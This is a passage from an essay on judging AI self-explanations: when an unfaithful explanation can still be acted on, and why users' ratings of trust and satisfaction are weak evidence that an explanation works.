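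*From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper with no experiment of its own, combines both positions. It proposes that people treat self-explanations as arguments, but also holds that an unfaithful one "cannot be safely acted upon". That is too strong, because some explanations can be checked directly. If a model's explanation for why 6,497 isn't prime is that it equals 73 times 89, a user who checks the multiplication can safely act on the answer, however the model reached it. The warning does apply to the refused applicant, whose next step depends on how the model actually made its decision.

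The label is the weak point of the second position. Participants in the study by Palod and colleagues usually judged that the one-sided explanations showed how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written them. A small label reading "argument, not reason" may not change this. A developer who relies on such a label should ask users, after a few cases, whether the text describes how the AI decided, and redesign the display if many say yes.

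The choice should be based on what the reader will do next. Refusal letters, checks for discrimination and decisions about whether to trust a model with new cases all depend on the model's reasons, so untested explanations should not be used for them. For a maths solution or a suggested correction to a program, an untested argument is acceptable if the reader can check it. A doctor looking at an X-ray is in both situations. She can see whether a shadow mentioned in the explanation is there, so she may use the argument for this patient, but it gives her no grounds for relying on the model with the next one.

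### Evidence that should not count towards approval

Developers seeking approval will often present questionnaire ratings of satisfaction, trust and faithfulness. These ratings should not count in the decision, because all three can rise when nothing else has improved. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people seemed to find answers with explanations more satisfying and reliable whether or not the answers were right. In the hate speech experiment, adding SHAP scores raised rated faithfulness without improving discrimination. Papenmeier and colleagues found that people's reported trust did not match how they acted.

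Asking users more questions doesn't help if their answers all reflect one general impression. In the skin study, participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.93.

Increased reliance isn't evidence of a good explanation either, because it is a benefit only where the AI is right. Some researchers still hope for it. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), an experiment in which people estimate house prices with an AI's help, predicts that one type of explanation will most improve understanding and increase reliance.

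Ratings do sometimes agree with performance. The language model's explanations of the LSAT problems had the highest ratings for clarity, understanding and trust, as well as the best scores. But the researchers needed the scores to know that the ratings were deserved. Ratings are useful for choosing between two interfaces that have both passed the other tests, since people may avoid one they find tiresome.
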